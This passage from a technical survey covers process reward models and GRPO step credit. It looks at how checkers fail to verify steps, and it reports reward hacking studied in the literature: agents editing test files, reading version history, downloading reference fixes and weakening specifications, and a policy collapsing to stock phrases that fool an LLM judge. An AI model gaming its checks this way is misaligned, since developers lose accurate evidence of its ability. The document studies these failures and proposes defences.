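Step rewards can also come from final results alone, as with the function that Jia and colleagues fitted to total rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2026) showed in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that ordinary GRPO contains such step rewards even when the developer supplies only an outcome reward.

Rollouts in a group often begin with identical text. Because GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all of its text, a shared opening receives the advantages of every rollout that contains it. This has the same effect on the opening as giving each of those rollouts their average advantage for that text. Sullivan and Koller therefore treat each shared stretch as a step and define its reward as the average outcome reward of the rollouts that share it. They prove that training on these step rewards gives exactly the same objective as GRPO with outcome rewards,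 assuming that every token in the group has equal weight and the software makes one update per batch.

Imagine a group of four attempts at the notebook problem. All four begin with the same correct first step. Two continue with "180 − 36 = 134", notice the slip and reach 32. The other two correctly write "180 − 36 = 144", but one of them divides wrongly later and misses the answer. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. If we treat each line as a unit, the hidden step rewards are these:

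| Step | Rollouts that share it | Step reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180 | all four | 0.75 | 0 |
| 180 − 36 = 134 | two, both successful | 1 | +0.58 |
| 180 − 36 = 144 | two, one successful | 0.5 | −0.58 |

The update makes the wrong subtraction more probable and the correct one less probable, and no part of the process checks either subtraction. Over many groups, such errors should average out if correct steps lead to success more often than wrong ones, which is why the method can work for training.

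If rollouts share no text, the hidden step reward is the same as the outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller found that rollouts often share openings in practice. They also corrected a flaw in how GRPO weights the hidden steps, and report that the corrected version trained about twice as fast.

They call this a process reward model because they define one as any function that divides a rollout into steps and assigns each a reward. An ordinary outcome reward also fits that definition, since it treats the whole rollout as one step. The definition is fine for a mathematical proof, but in a training report, "we used a process reward model" would suggest to most readers that something had examined the steps.

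### How well trained PRMs detect errors

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether PRMs can find mistakes. GPT-4o inserted eight kinds of error into correct solutions from PRM800K. A ninth category contains different correct solutions to the same problem, which a PRM should accept. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the problems and approved over 92 per cent of the changes. The best of the 25 models tested, a version of Google's Gemini 2, scored 68.8 out of 100, compared with 83.8 for people. The best open PRM scored 68.2 and Math-Shepherd 47.0. These models are old by now, so the gap may have narrowed.

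Part of the gap comes from what the benchmark counts as an error. The best open PRM scored 73.7 at finding statements that contradict known facts but only 50.4 at finding redundant steps. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy doesn't make a solution incorrect. A PRM that learned to recognise correct steps should accept a redundant one, so a low score there may mean that it was built to judge correctness rather than redundancy.

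A PRM can also be useful for choosing answers even when it is poor at assessing individual steps. Xie and colleagues tested PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none. A model trained on raw continuation labels scored 30.4 out of 100. Removing the self-corrected continuations raised the score to 44.3, and repeatedly revising labels that strongly conflicted with the PRM's predictions raised it to 57.4. Another PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5. Yet when the last two were each used to pick the best of eight solutions, their choices were right 75.9 and 76.1 per cent of the time. Either would suit someone who needs good answers, but the gap on ProcessBench is a clear reason to prefer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when citing scores as evidence about particular steps.

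In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) asked whether scores stay the same when a solution changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They rewrote solutions by restating earlier steps, reordering independent steps, or inserting phrases such as "clearly". They tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions. Restatements raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of cases. This fits the *PRMBENCH* finding that the same model was poor at spotting redundancy.

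Simple arithmetic explains how padding can help. If a solution's score is the average of its $k$ step scores, $\bar r$, then adding $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$ changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right)$$

If a solution has four steps averaging 0.7, adding two restatements that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.78, although the solution is no better. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would instead lower the product, because each added score is below 1.

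Reordering affected Math-Shepherd most. The correlation between its scores and correct final answers was only 0.38 before reordering and fell by 0.15, while 32.8 per cent of the scores rose by more than a tenth. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 rewritten solutions and found that 11.3 per cent of the reordered ones no longer made sense. Shihab and colleagues removed the flagged cases, but if similar ones remained among the unreviewed solutions, some of the changes in score may have been justified.

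The table below shows what each source of step credit measures, assuming the check ran. The last column gives the result for "180 − 36 = 134", an error the policy later corrected.

| Source of the score | What a high score means | Did anyone or anything evaluate the step? | Result for the repaired slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | A person accepted the step under the labelling rules | Yes, a person | Negative |
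| Continuation label | A particular model could reach the right answer from there | No, only the final answers of the continuations | 0.9 (soft) or 1 (hard) |
| Discriminative PRM | The step resembles steps that had high labels in training | Yes, a trained model | Near 0 after human labels, near 0.9 after soft continuation labels |
| Generative judge | After its critique, the judge found "yes" more probable than "no" | Yes, a language model | Low, if the judge notices the slip |
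| Fixed rule | The step satisfies the rule as written | Yes, but only against that rule | Fail |
| Hidden step reward in GRPO | Rollouts that contained the step tended to end well | No | 1 in the group of four |

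## How can a step be credited without being checked?

A step can receive credit without a valid check of its content. The checker may never run, may run on the wrong text, or may return the same verdict whatever the step contains. The policy may interfere with the check, or the software may copy the result of the whole rollout onto its steps. The measurements in this section come from checks of whole answers, code patches and agent runs, so applying them to single steps is an inference.

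### The checker does not run

The timeout at step 3 of the notebook problem is one way to end up with a default reward. A crash on unfamiliar notation can have the same effect, as can a library missing from one of the machines. A developer may also choose to check only a sample of the steps to save money. If the default is 1, the log gets this line in every case:

`step=3 score=1.0`

How often a checker fails to return a verdict depends on the checker and on how the answer is written. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be an error. Each check had a five-second limit, and Xin recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.

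| Program | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of all correct answers | Accepted, of those it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage comparison (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Text normaliser | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Math-Verify, set to read mathematical markup | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The three-stage program never rejected a correct answer. It failed only by crashing while reading the input, and it returned no verdict on any of 2,062 unreduced fractions or 634 sets. The text normaliser returned a verdict on every answer but wrongly rejected 4.8 per cent. The first program needs a better parser and the second a better comparison, but a developer could not learn this from a log of ones and zeros.

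Crashes can also make a checker look strict. If a program crashes on every wrong answer of some kind, it accepts none of them, and a careless auditor would report a false-positive rate of zero. Xin enters "N/A" in such cases. The perfect score in the table can mislead too, because it covers only correct answers. The program with that score accepted every wrong answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

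Some rewards count errors, and then a check that never started looks like a perfect result. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* scores a program by how many proof requirements it meets. If a task has $N_c$ requirements of type $c$ and the verifier reports $e_c$ failures, the score for that type is

$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

A program that does not compile never reaches the proof stage, so the verifier reports no failures and the formula would give it full marks. The designers noticed this and assign it 0 instead. A judge that lists the mistakes in a step would have the same problem if its reply were cut off before the list began.

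Even careful engineers can miss a silent default. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe software for training coding agents. It records which parts of the network processed each token, but its buffer was too small, and the code wrote zeros for whatever didn't fit instead of raising an error. Before they diagnosed the problem, the record covered only 24 per cent of the tokens. A reward pipeline can lose verdicts in the same way.

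### The checker examines the wrong thing

A check can also finish normally after examining something other than the policy's step. A log that includes verdicts would then contain a real one:

`step=3 verdict=pass score=1.0`

Software that caches verdicts to save time can easily credit a step that was never checked. Reusing a verdict is safe if the software matches everything the verdict depended on: the problem, the earlier steps, the exact text of the step and the version of the checker. If it matches only the problem and the step number, a pass for "144 ÷ 9 = 16" in one rollout will also be applied to "144 ÷ 9 = 18" in the next. Truncation can have the same effect if a judge accepts only a limited amount of text and the software cuts off a long rollout before the step to be assessed.

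A checker may grade the reference solution instead of the policy's work. In about 2.5 per cent of the coding tasks they inspected, Du and colleagues found a grader that applied the reference patch, the known correct fix, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work. The equivalent for steps would be a judge whose instructions contain the reference step in place of the policy's step. As with the unreadable reference answers, this would inflate the average score in the log while teaching the policy little.

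Outdated evidence has a similar effect. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, studied a benchmark in which agents fill in business forms. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent changes a field the task did not mention, but submitting the form loads a new page and clears the flag. Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, and it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an unrequested field.

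When the verifier checked after every field entry, it caught every unrequested field that the run filled first, but it still passed all 8 runs that filled an unrequested text or reference field last. A modified verifier that kept the flag outside the page caught those runs too. More frequent checks are therefore not enough if the evidence disappears before the last check.

### The verdict does not depend on the step

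Sometimes the checker receives the right text and passes it, but would have passed almost anything. The log line is the same as when the checker receives the wrong text, and it again records a verdict the checker actually returned.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave language-model judges a question, its correct answer, and one of ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that announces a solution. Because the responses had no content, every approval was a false positive. The table shows the average false-positive rate over five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

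| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
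| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are old, and the pattern matters more now than the exact rates. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, has a low average rate, but its rate for one phrase on one set of competition problems is 87 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues began the study after a training run went wrong. They had trained a small Qwen model with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, and the small model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94.26 per cent of its outputs consisted of a single stock opening phrase. The judge still rated about 90 per cent of the outputs correct, so anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model could solve most of the questions.

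This failure did not show in the judge's performance on normal answers, on which its agreement with people was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that the more accurate of two related judges could be easier to fool. The judge with an accuracy of 0.979 approved two kinds of empty response on 63 and 61 per cent of problems. The model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, approved them on 13 and 37 per cent.

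Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges approve empty answers because they solve the problem themselves and compare their own result with the reference, instead of assessing the response. When they removed the question from the instructions to Qwen2.5 72B, its false-positive rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6 per cent to zero, which supports this explanation. But on a set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent, so this can't be the whole explanation.

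Neither of their remedies transfers easily to steps. One was to withhold the question from the judge, but a step judge usually needs it to tell whether a correct calculation is relevant. The other, which produced the two Master-RM models, was to train judges to reject 20,000 opening sentences taken from solutions. An opening sentence such as "To find each class's share, we first need the number of notebooks" is a poor answer but a good first step. A step judge therefore has to accept some sentences that contain no mathematics, which makes it harder to stop it from accepting a rollout made up entirely of such sentences.

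Programs that grade a run can also pass it without checking every step. Abrich also examined a task in which an agent asks colleagues to pay their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three payment requests. If the agent sends one of them twice, the tests still pass, because they match requests to people but don't count them. Since the duplicate doesn't change the verdict, any method that passes the run's reward to its steps would credit it too. Adding a test that counts the requests fixed the problem.

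Such cases differ from checks that are merely incomplete. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong patches for 49 programming tasks and ran each task's tests on them. For 22.4 per cent of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch from one model that behaved differently from the correct one. With a stronger model, the figure was 57.8 per cent. The tests did examine these patches, and they rejected most of the first model's wrong ones. A pass from them is weak evidence that a patch is correct, but a pass from a judge that approves 90 per cent of empty answers provides hardly any evidence.

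### The policy changes the check

An agent that can edit files or run commands may be able to change the tests that will grade it. If it changes them so that its work passes, the checker runs on the right work and correctly reports that the tests passed, so the log again contains `verdict=pass score=1.0`.

Du and colleagues list six ways in which rewards lost their connection to the agent's work while they were developing their software. The rates are from before they added the defences.

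| What went wrong | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works, and restore it for grading |
| The agent downloaded the reference fix | 1.9% | Block network access with a firewall that the agent cannot modify |
| The agent edited test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any changes to them |
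| The grader applied the reference fix | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks, and raise an alert if suspicious rewards appear in training |
| The grader needed network access | Not measured | Package everything it needs in advance |
| The project was only partly built | Not measured | Stop immediately and report a setup failure instead of a zero reward |

Of these failures, only editing the tests changes the check itself. An agent that copies the reference fix submits correct work and should pass, but its reward is no longer evidence that it can solve the problem. The last three failures can happen without any misbehaviour by the agent, so a developer who looks only for cheating would miss them. Du and colleagues caution that their defences cover the failures they observed and may not stop others.

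A policy can also change the task it is scored on. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the model has to write a program that meets a formal specification, and it could make the proof easier by weakening the specification. A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and can overrule the verifier. A fully verified program with the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0. The designers also fix the list of requirements before the attempt begins, so the model gains nothing by adding easy ones.

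The same could happen in the notebook problem without access to files. Suppose the policy first restates the task and leaves out the 36 notebooks for the office. If the checker takes the task from that restatement, every later step may pass. The developer can prevent this by giving the checker the original question.

### The outcome becomes a step score

Some pipelines have no step checker at all. The software has one result for the rollout and a column of step scores to fill, so it copies the result into each row:

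`step=1 score=1.0`
`step=2 score=1.0`
`step=3 score=1.0`
`step=4 score=1.0`

A failed rollout gets four zeros, even if three of its steps were correct. Because the scores are identical, a reader may suspect that the steps weren't checked individually. That clue disappears if the software reduces the credit by a tenth for each step further from the end. The successful rollout then gets 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, which could be mistaken for the scores of a checker that grew more confident as the solution progressed. The 0.90 for step 3 shows only that it was the second-to-last step.

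When a method is more elaborate, it can be harder to see that it credits steps without checking them. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a way to turn sparse judgements into dense rewards, starting with a judge that reads a complete output and answers True or False on whether it meets a criterion. The denser rewards may be useful for training, but the judge never assessed the individual steps.

A method called Gradient-Aligned Reward, from Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, goes by the name of a process reward although it gives one number to each rollout. If the final answer is correct, the software works out how the model's internal activity would have to change to make the rollout's text more probable. It does the same for an expert's solution and measures how similar the two are. The reward is

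$$1 + 0.5 \times \max(0, \hat b)$$

where $\hat b$ is the rollout's similarity minus the average for the correct rollouts in its group, and a small penalty applies for bad formatting. Rollouts with a wrong answer get no bonus.

This outperformed ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics. But on six problems with several valid methods, correct rollouts that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for correct rollouts that used another. A low bonus may therefore mean only that the model used a different valid method.

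### Failing open, failing closed or leaving the step out

When a check returns no verdict, the pipeline can score the step as a pass (fail open), score it as a failure (fail closed) or leave it out of the update. The table adds the third option to the earlier comparison of two notebook rollouts under the process version of GRPO. One rollout has a timeout at step 3, and the other has completed scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

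| Treatment of the missing verdict | Advantage of step 1 | Advantage of step 3 | Advantage of step 1 in the other rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open (score 1) | +2.31 | +1.15 | −2.31 |
| Fail closed (score 0) | +1.03 | −0.52 | −1.03 |
| Leave out the score | +1.90 | +0.63 | −1.90 |
| Leave out the score and the step's text | +1.90 | none | −1.90 |

If the software leaves out only step 3's score, the step still gets an advantage of +0.63, because step 4's score counts towards it. To keep an unchecked step out of the update, the software must also exclude the step's text. Failing closed can also credit an unchecked step. If the timeout had occurred at step 1 instead, and the other three steps had passed, step 1 would have scored 0 and still received an advantage of +1.03.

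Failing open is convenient, and it does little damage if failures are rare and unrelated to what the policy writes, but those are strong assumptions. If long or strangely formatted steps make the checker crash, the pipeline rewards the policy for writing them.

Failing closed removes that incentive. It makes particular sense when the policy helped cause the failure, for example by writing a program whose proof takes too long to check. But it also punishes correct work. If the three-stage program in Xin's audit failed closed, it would deny credit to 12.7 per cent of the correct answers, including every unreduced fraction. The policy would learn to avoid certain notation, which the developer didn't intend. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case with ordinary rejections, in which a policy began to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

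Recording a zero when a check fails to run also distorts measurement. In one run by Du and colleagues, the average reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150, although the model hadn't become worse. Because of a fault in setting up the tasks, only 60 of the 172 attempts had reached the checker. In another experiment, they measured the same model four times. The results differed by up to 2.4 percentage points when they counted technical failures as zeros, but by only 0.8 when they left the failures out.

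Stricter checks can also penalize correct work. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to catch wrong patches that the original tests accepted, and 61.9 per cent of the new tests failed on the reference solution. Running each new test on work known to be correct exposes this fault before the test affects any rewards.

Leaving failures out avoids both unearned credit and undeserved penalties. Du and colleagues excluded between 2.4 and 7.1 per cent of rollouts, depending on the agent software. They excluded setup failures and attempts that ran out of time, but kept attempts that ran out of turns or tokens, since those limits are part of the task. Excluding attempts that ran out of time is debatable, because an attempt may be slow because of either the machines or the agent.

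When unresolved cases are excluded, the remaining ones may no longer be representative, as agulati18 warned. Abrich planned 84 comparisons on the business forms, but 48 ended without usable evidence. In the other 36, the verifier missed the unrequested change every time. Counting the unresolved cases as rejections would have wrongly lowered the miss rate from 100 to 43 per cent. But the 36 cases cover only two of the four forms, so the result doesn't show how the verifier performs on the other two. If a step checker times out mostly on long steps, a policy trained without those steps gets no direct feedback on them, and a wrong step that stalls the checker goes unpenalized.

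No treatment is best in every case. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising responses cut off at the length limit adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. For training, it seems most sensible to withhold credit when the policy caused the failure and to leave the step out when the equipment caused it. When scores serve as evidence, the advantage of failing closed is that every positive score has a passing verdict behind it. That guarantee is worth little if the checker reads a cached step or approves empty ones, because the pipeline then detects no failure and its default never applies.

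A pipeline can also try a second checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that consults a small language model whenever a rule-based checker rejects an answer. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6 per cent to the time for each training step, though its developers did not report how often the small model approves wrong answers. The same arrangement could provide a verdict when the first checker times out, but a 1 in the log could then come from either checker, and one may be much more reliable than the other.

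## How does the checker's reliability pass into the credit?

A score can't tell us more about a step than the process that produced it, and a little algebra shows how much is lost when a check errs or doesn't run. Suppose the checker returns pass or fail, and the pipeline gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Five numbers describe the arrangement:

- $p$, the share of the policy's steps that are correct, meaning that they have whatever property the checker is supposed to test
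- $e$, the probability that the check runs
- $t$, the true-positive rate: how often a completed check passes a correct step
- $f$, the false-positive rate: how often a completed check passes a wrong step
- $d$, the default reward when the check does not run

Assume for now that whether a check runs has nothing to do with the step. A correct step then earns $et + (1-e)d$ on average, and a wrong step earns $ef + (1-e)d$. The difference is the reward gap:

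$$\big[et + (1-e)d\big] - \big[ef + (1-e)d\big] = e(t-f)$$

The default cancels because correct and wrong steps receive it equally often. Training compares steps with one another, so it depends mainly on this gap. Someone who reads the log wants a different number, the probability that a credited step is correct, which statisticians call precision. If the pipeline fails open ($d = 1$), it is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{credited}) = \frac{p\,[et + (1-e)]}{p\,[et + (1-e)] + (1-p)\,[ef + (1-e)]}$$

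If the pipeline fails closed ($d = 0$), the $(1-e)$ terms disappear and $e$ cancels, leaving $pt/[pt + (1-p)f]$, the same result as if every check had run.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of steps are correct, and that the checker passes 95 per cent of correct steps and 10 per cent of wrong ones.

| What happens | Average score | Credited steps with a verdict | Precision | Reward gap |
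|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker runs on every step | 0.70 | 100% | 95.7% | 0.85 |
| It skips 10% of steps at random, and they score 1 | 0.73 | 86% | 92.1% | 0.765 |
| It skips 10% of steps at random, and they score 0 | 0.63 | 100% | 95.7% | 0.765 |
| 40% of wrong steps escape the check, and they score 1 | 0.80 | 85% | 82.8% | 0.49 |

Random skips reduce the gap by a tenth, which might hardly affect a training run, but the scores lose much more of their value as evidence. If the checker always runs, a correct step is 9.5 times as likely to earn credit as a wrong one (0.95 against 0.10). If skipped steps score 1, it is only 5 times as likely (0.955 against 0.19). Precision falls by less than 4 points because most steps were correct. On harder problems, where perhaps only 30 per cent of steps are correct, the same skips would lower precision from 80.3 to 68.3 per cent, and the gap would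 still be 0.765.

In the last row, the checker runs on every correct step, but 40 per cent of the wrong ones make it time out. These timeouts affect 12 per cent of all steps. A wrong step earns 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 = 0.46 on average, so the gap is 0.49. If a share $u$ of wrong steps causes timeouts, the gap is $0.85 - 0.9u$, so wrong steps earn more than correct ones once $u$ exceeds about 94 per cent. Random skips can't cause this reversal, because $e(t-f)$ stays positive as long as some checks run and the checker passes correct steps more often than wrong ones.

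Execution coverage is nearly the same in the second and fourth rows, where 86 and 85 per cent of credited steps have a verdict. The rows differ in the credited steps without a verdict, of which 70 per cent are correct in the second row and none in the fourth. The average score doesn't help either, since it is highest in the row with the lowest precision.

If the escaped steps in the last row had scored 0, precision would have been 97.4 per cent and the gap 0.89. Both are better than if the checker had run on every step, because in this example a timeout is a sign that the step is wrong. Scoring timeouts 0 can also shrink the gap. If 40 per cent of the correct steps, and no wrong ones, had timed out and scored 0, the gap would have been 0.47.

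If the checker has an independent 10 per cent chance of skipping each step, it checks every step in only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of ten-step rollouts. If the skips aren't independent, the share of fully checked rollouts can be quite different at the same average skip rate. It would be 90 per cent if a fault removed all the checks from one rollout in ten, and zero if a fault removed exactly one check from every rollout.

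Precision compounds in the same way. If the steps were independent, which real steps rarely are, the chance that ten credited steps are all correct would be 64 per cent with full checking, 44 per cent with credited random skips and 15 per cent in the last row.

### Youden's index and the speed of learning

The quantity $t - f$ is called Youden's index, or $J$, and it measures how well a test separates two groups. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong work equally often. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relation for checks of whole answers. If $r^*$ is the reward a perfect checker would give and $\tilde r$ the reward actually given, then

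$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = J\,r^* + f$$

A checker that skips steps at random behaves like one that always runs but has a $J$ of $e(t-f)$. Comparing each rollout with its group removes the constant $f$ and leaves a smaller signal, scaled by $J$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on the error rates.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, $q$ is the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(q)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The probability then changes at the rate

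$$\frac{dq}{d\tau} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(q)}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

where $\tau$ is training time. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, the policy keeps improving towards perfect accuracy, however noisy the checker. If $J$ is zero, accuracy only drifts at random, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": a checker with a $J$ of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one but ends up in the same place.

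Two checkers with the same $J$ can have different values of $J/\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on which errors they make. For example, a lenient checker that accepts all correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.3, as does a strict checker that accepts 30 per cent of correct answers and no wrong ones. On a question that the policy gets right one time in eight, $J/\sigma$ is 0.68 for the lenient checker and 1.58 for the strict one, because rare successes stand out more when the checker doesn't also reward most failures. When the policy is right 95 per cent of the time, the lenient checker has the higher ratio, at 2.47 compared with 0.66. This may help explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives in the experiments of Rad and colleagues, whose policy began with about 13 per cent accuracy.

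The promise of the same final accuracy also depends on the training method. Many developers add a penalty, known as a KL penalty, that keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analysed GRPO with this penalty and found that accuracy after each round of training follows from accuracy before it:

$$q_{k+1} = \left[1 + \frac{1-q_{\text{ref}}}{q_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(q_k)}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

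Here $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's accuracy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The full formula also contains a small constant that prevents division by zero. They prove that the accuracy at which this settles is strictly lower with random errors than without, though still above the reference model's. For example, if the reference model is right half the time and $\beta$ is 1, a perfect checker brings accuracy close to 100 per cent, while a checker of whole answers with the error rates in the second row of the table brings it only to about 93 per cent. Longer training would not close this gap.

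### Errors that depend on the response

All these results assume that the checker is equally likely to credit any wrong answer, and equally likely to reject any correct one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random. They call an error systematic if it depends on what the response contains, such as a keyword or a format. The rates $t$ and $f$ stay fixed if the errors are random, but can change during training if the errors are systematic, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid those errors.

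Missing checks are often systematic. For example, Rad and colleagues point out that their software gives overlong attempts a zero, which can lower the effective $J$ if a deteriorating policy starts to write longer answers.

Cai and colleagues show where the algebra breaks down. Let $g$ be the change to the model's parameters that would make a given response more probable. Among responses of equal correctness, the average update is

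$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,g \mid r^*] = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*]\;\mathbb{E}[g \mid r^*] + \text{Cov}(\tilde r, g \mid r^*)$$

If the errors are random, the covariance term is zero and only the scaling by $J$ remains. But if wrong answers in a certain style earn credit more often than other wrong answers, the covariance term pushes the policy towards that style. The size and direction of this push can't be calculated from the checker's average error rates.

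In the last row of the table, for instance, the average reward of 0.46 for wrong steps combines two groups. Wrong steps that make the checker time out receive 1, and all other wrong steps receive 0.10. Correct steps receive 0.95. The policy therefore gets the highest reward for wrong steps that make the checker time out, even though wrong steps on average receive much less than correct ones.

A crude model of selection shows where this could lead. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of step by its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The share of correct steps rises from 70 to 84 per cent in two rounds, as ordinary wrong steps die out. By then, nearly all the remaining wrong steps are ones that stall the checker, so the reward gap has turned negative. The share of correct steps then falls slowly and is below half by round 35. The average score still rises in every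 round, from 0.80 to 0.98, so someone watching only the reward curve would see steady progress. Real updates are more complicated, so the number of rounds means little.

Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous. The checker's error rate falls as the policy learns to avoid notation that the checker rejects, and these errors don't reward the policy for becoming less correct.

The harm from a systematic false positive should depend on how good the responses containing its trigger are. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to those responses. In the worked example, a perfect checker would give correct steps an advantage of about +0.65 and wrong ones about −1.53. Only wrong steps stall the checker, so stalling has a conditional advantage of −1.53. A stock phrase that is equally common in correct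 and wrong steps would have a conditional advantage of 0, so rewarding it would waste effort without directly favouring mistakes. Egashira and colleagues argue that the conditional advantage matters together with how often the policy initially produces the trigger, and they tested this idea in training runs. The initial frequency matters because a policy that never produces a trigger can't learn to use it.

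The theory of random checker errors is much more developed than the theory of errors the policy can exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet extended the analysis of Rad and colleagues to exploitable errors.

### What the credit does not inherit

Random errors average out over many steps, so a log can support a claim about the whole even if it can't support one about any particular step. Suppose we know that the second row of the table describes our checker. Correct steps earn 0.955 on average and wrong ones 0.19, so an average score of 0.7255 implies that a share of

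$$\frac{0.7255 - 0.19}{0.955 - 0.19} = 0.70$$

of the steps is correct, which is right. Cai and colleagues use the same idea to correct the rewards themselves and sketch a version for step rewards. The correction turns each 1 into about 1.06 and each 0 into about −0.25. These rewards are right on average, but a step with 1.06 is no more likely to be correct than it was with 1.

The correction also depends on describing the checker's errors correctly. If the checker missed wrong steps as in the last row, the average score would be 0.803, and the same calculation would put the share of correct steps at 80 per cent instead of 70.

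Errors that leave the ranking of steps intact also do little harm in training. If a checker gives every correct step 0.8 and every wrong step 0.3, all its scores are off, but GRPO normalises them to the same values as scores of 1 and 0. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* therefore measures *selection error*, which is how often a checker prefers the worse of two responses, with a tie counting as half an error. For a checker that gives only 1 or 0, the selection error between a correct and a wrong step is $(1-J)/2$. This gives 7.5 per cent for the first row of the table, about 12 per cent for the second and third, and 25.5 per cent for the last.

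The size of a checker's errors can be a poor guide to how well it ranks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested checkers on explanations of why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, where software can compute the true score exactly. One checker looked only at whether an explanation mentioned the features that mattered. Its scores were off by 0.090 on average, and its selection error was 13.2 per cent. Another checker, which misread each feature with a probability of 15 per cent, was off by 0.156 on average, but its selection error was only slightly higher, at 14.3 per cent. The first checker also erred in a consistent direction, because it gave full marks to explanations padded with irrelevant features. A policy can learn to exploit this by padding its explanations, but it can't learn to exploit random misreadings.

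Step rewards need an extra condition because the process version of GRPO adds up the scores of several steps. Suppose one rollout deserves scores of 1 and 0 for its two steps, and another deserves 0.6 and 0.6. The second should rank higher, with a total of 1.2 against 1. A checker that reports the square of each true score ranks all the individual steps correctly, but it gives the second rollout a total of 0.72 and the first a total of 1. The checker must therefore preserve the relative distances between step scores as well as their order.

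A later check can add to the evidence from the first. Assume a second checker has the same error rates as the first, but its errors are independent. If it also passes a credited step from the second row, the probability that the step is correct rises from 92.1 to 99.1 per cent. For the last row, the probability rises from 82.8 to 97.9 per cent, provided that the steps that stalled the first checker don't also stall the second.

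But independence is hard to achieve. A second judge adds no information if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading language-model judges overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

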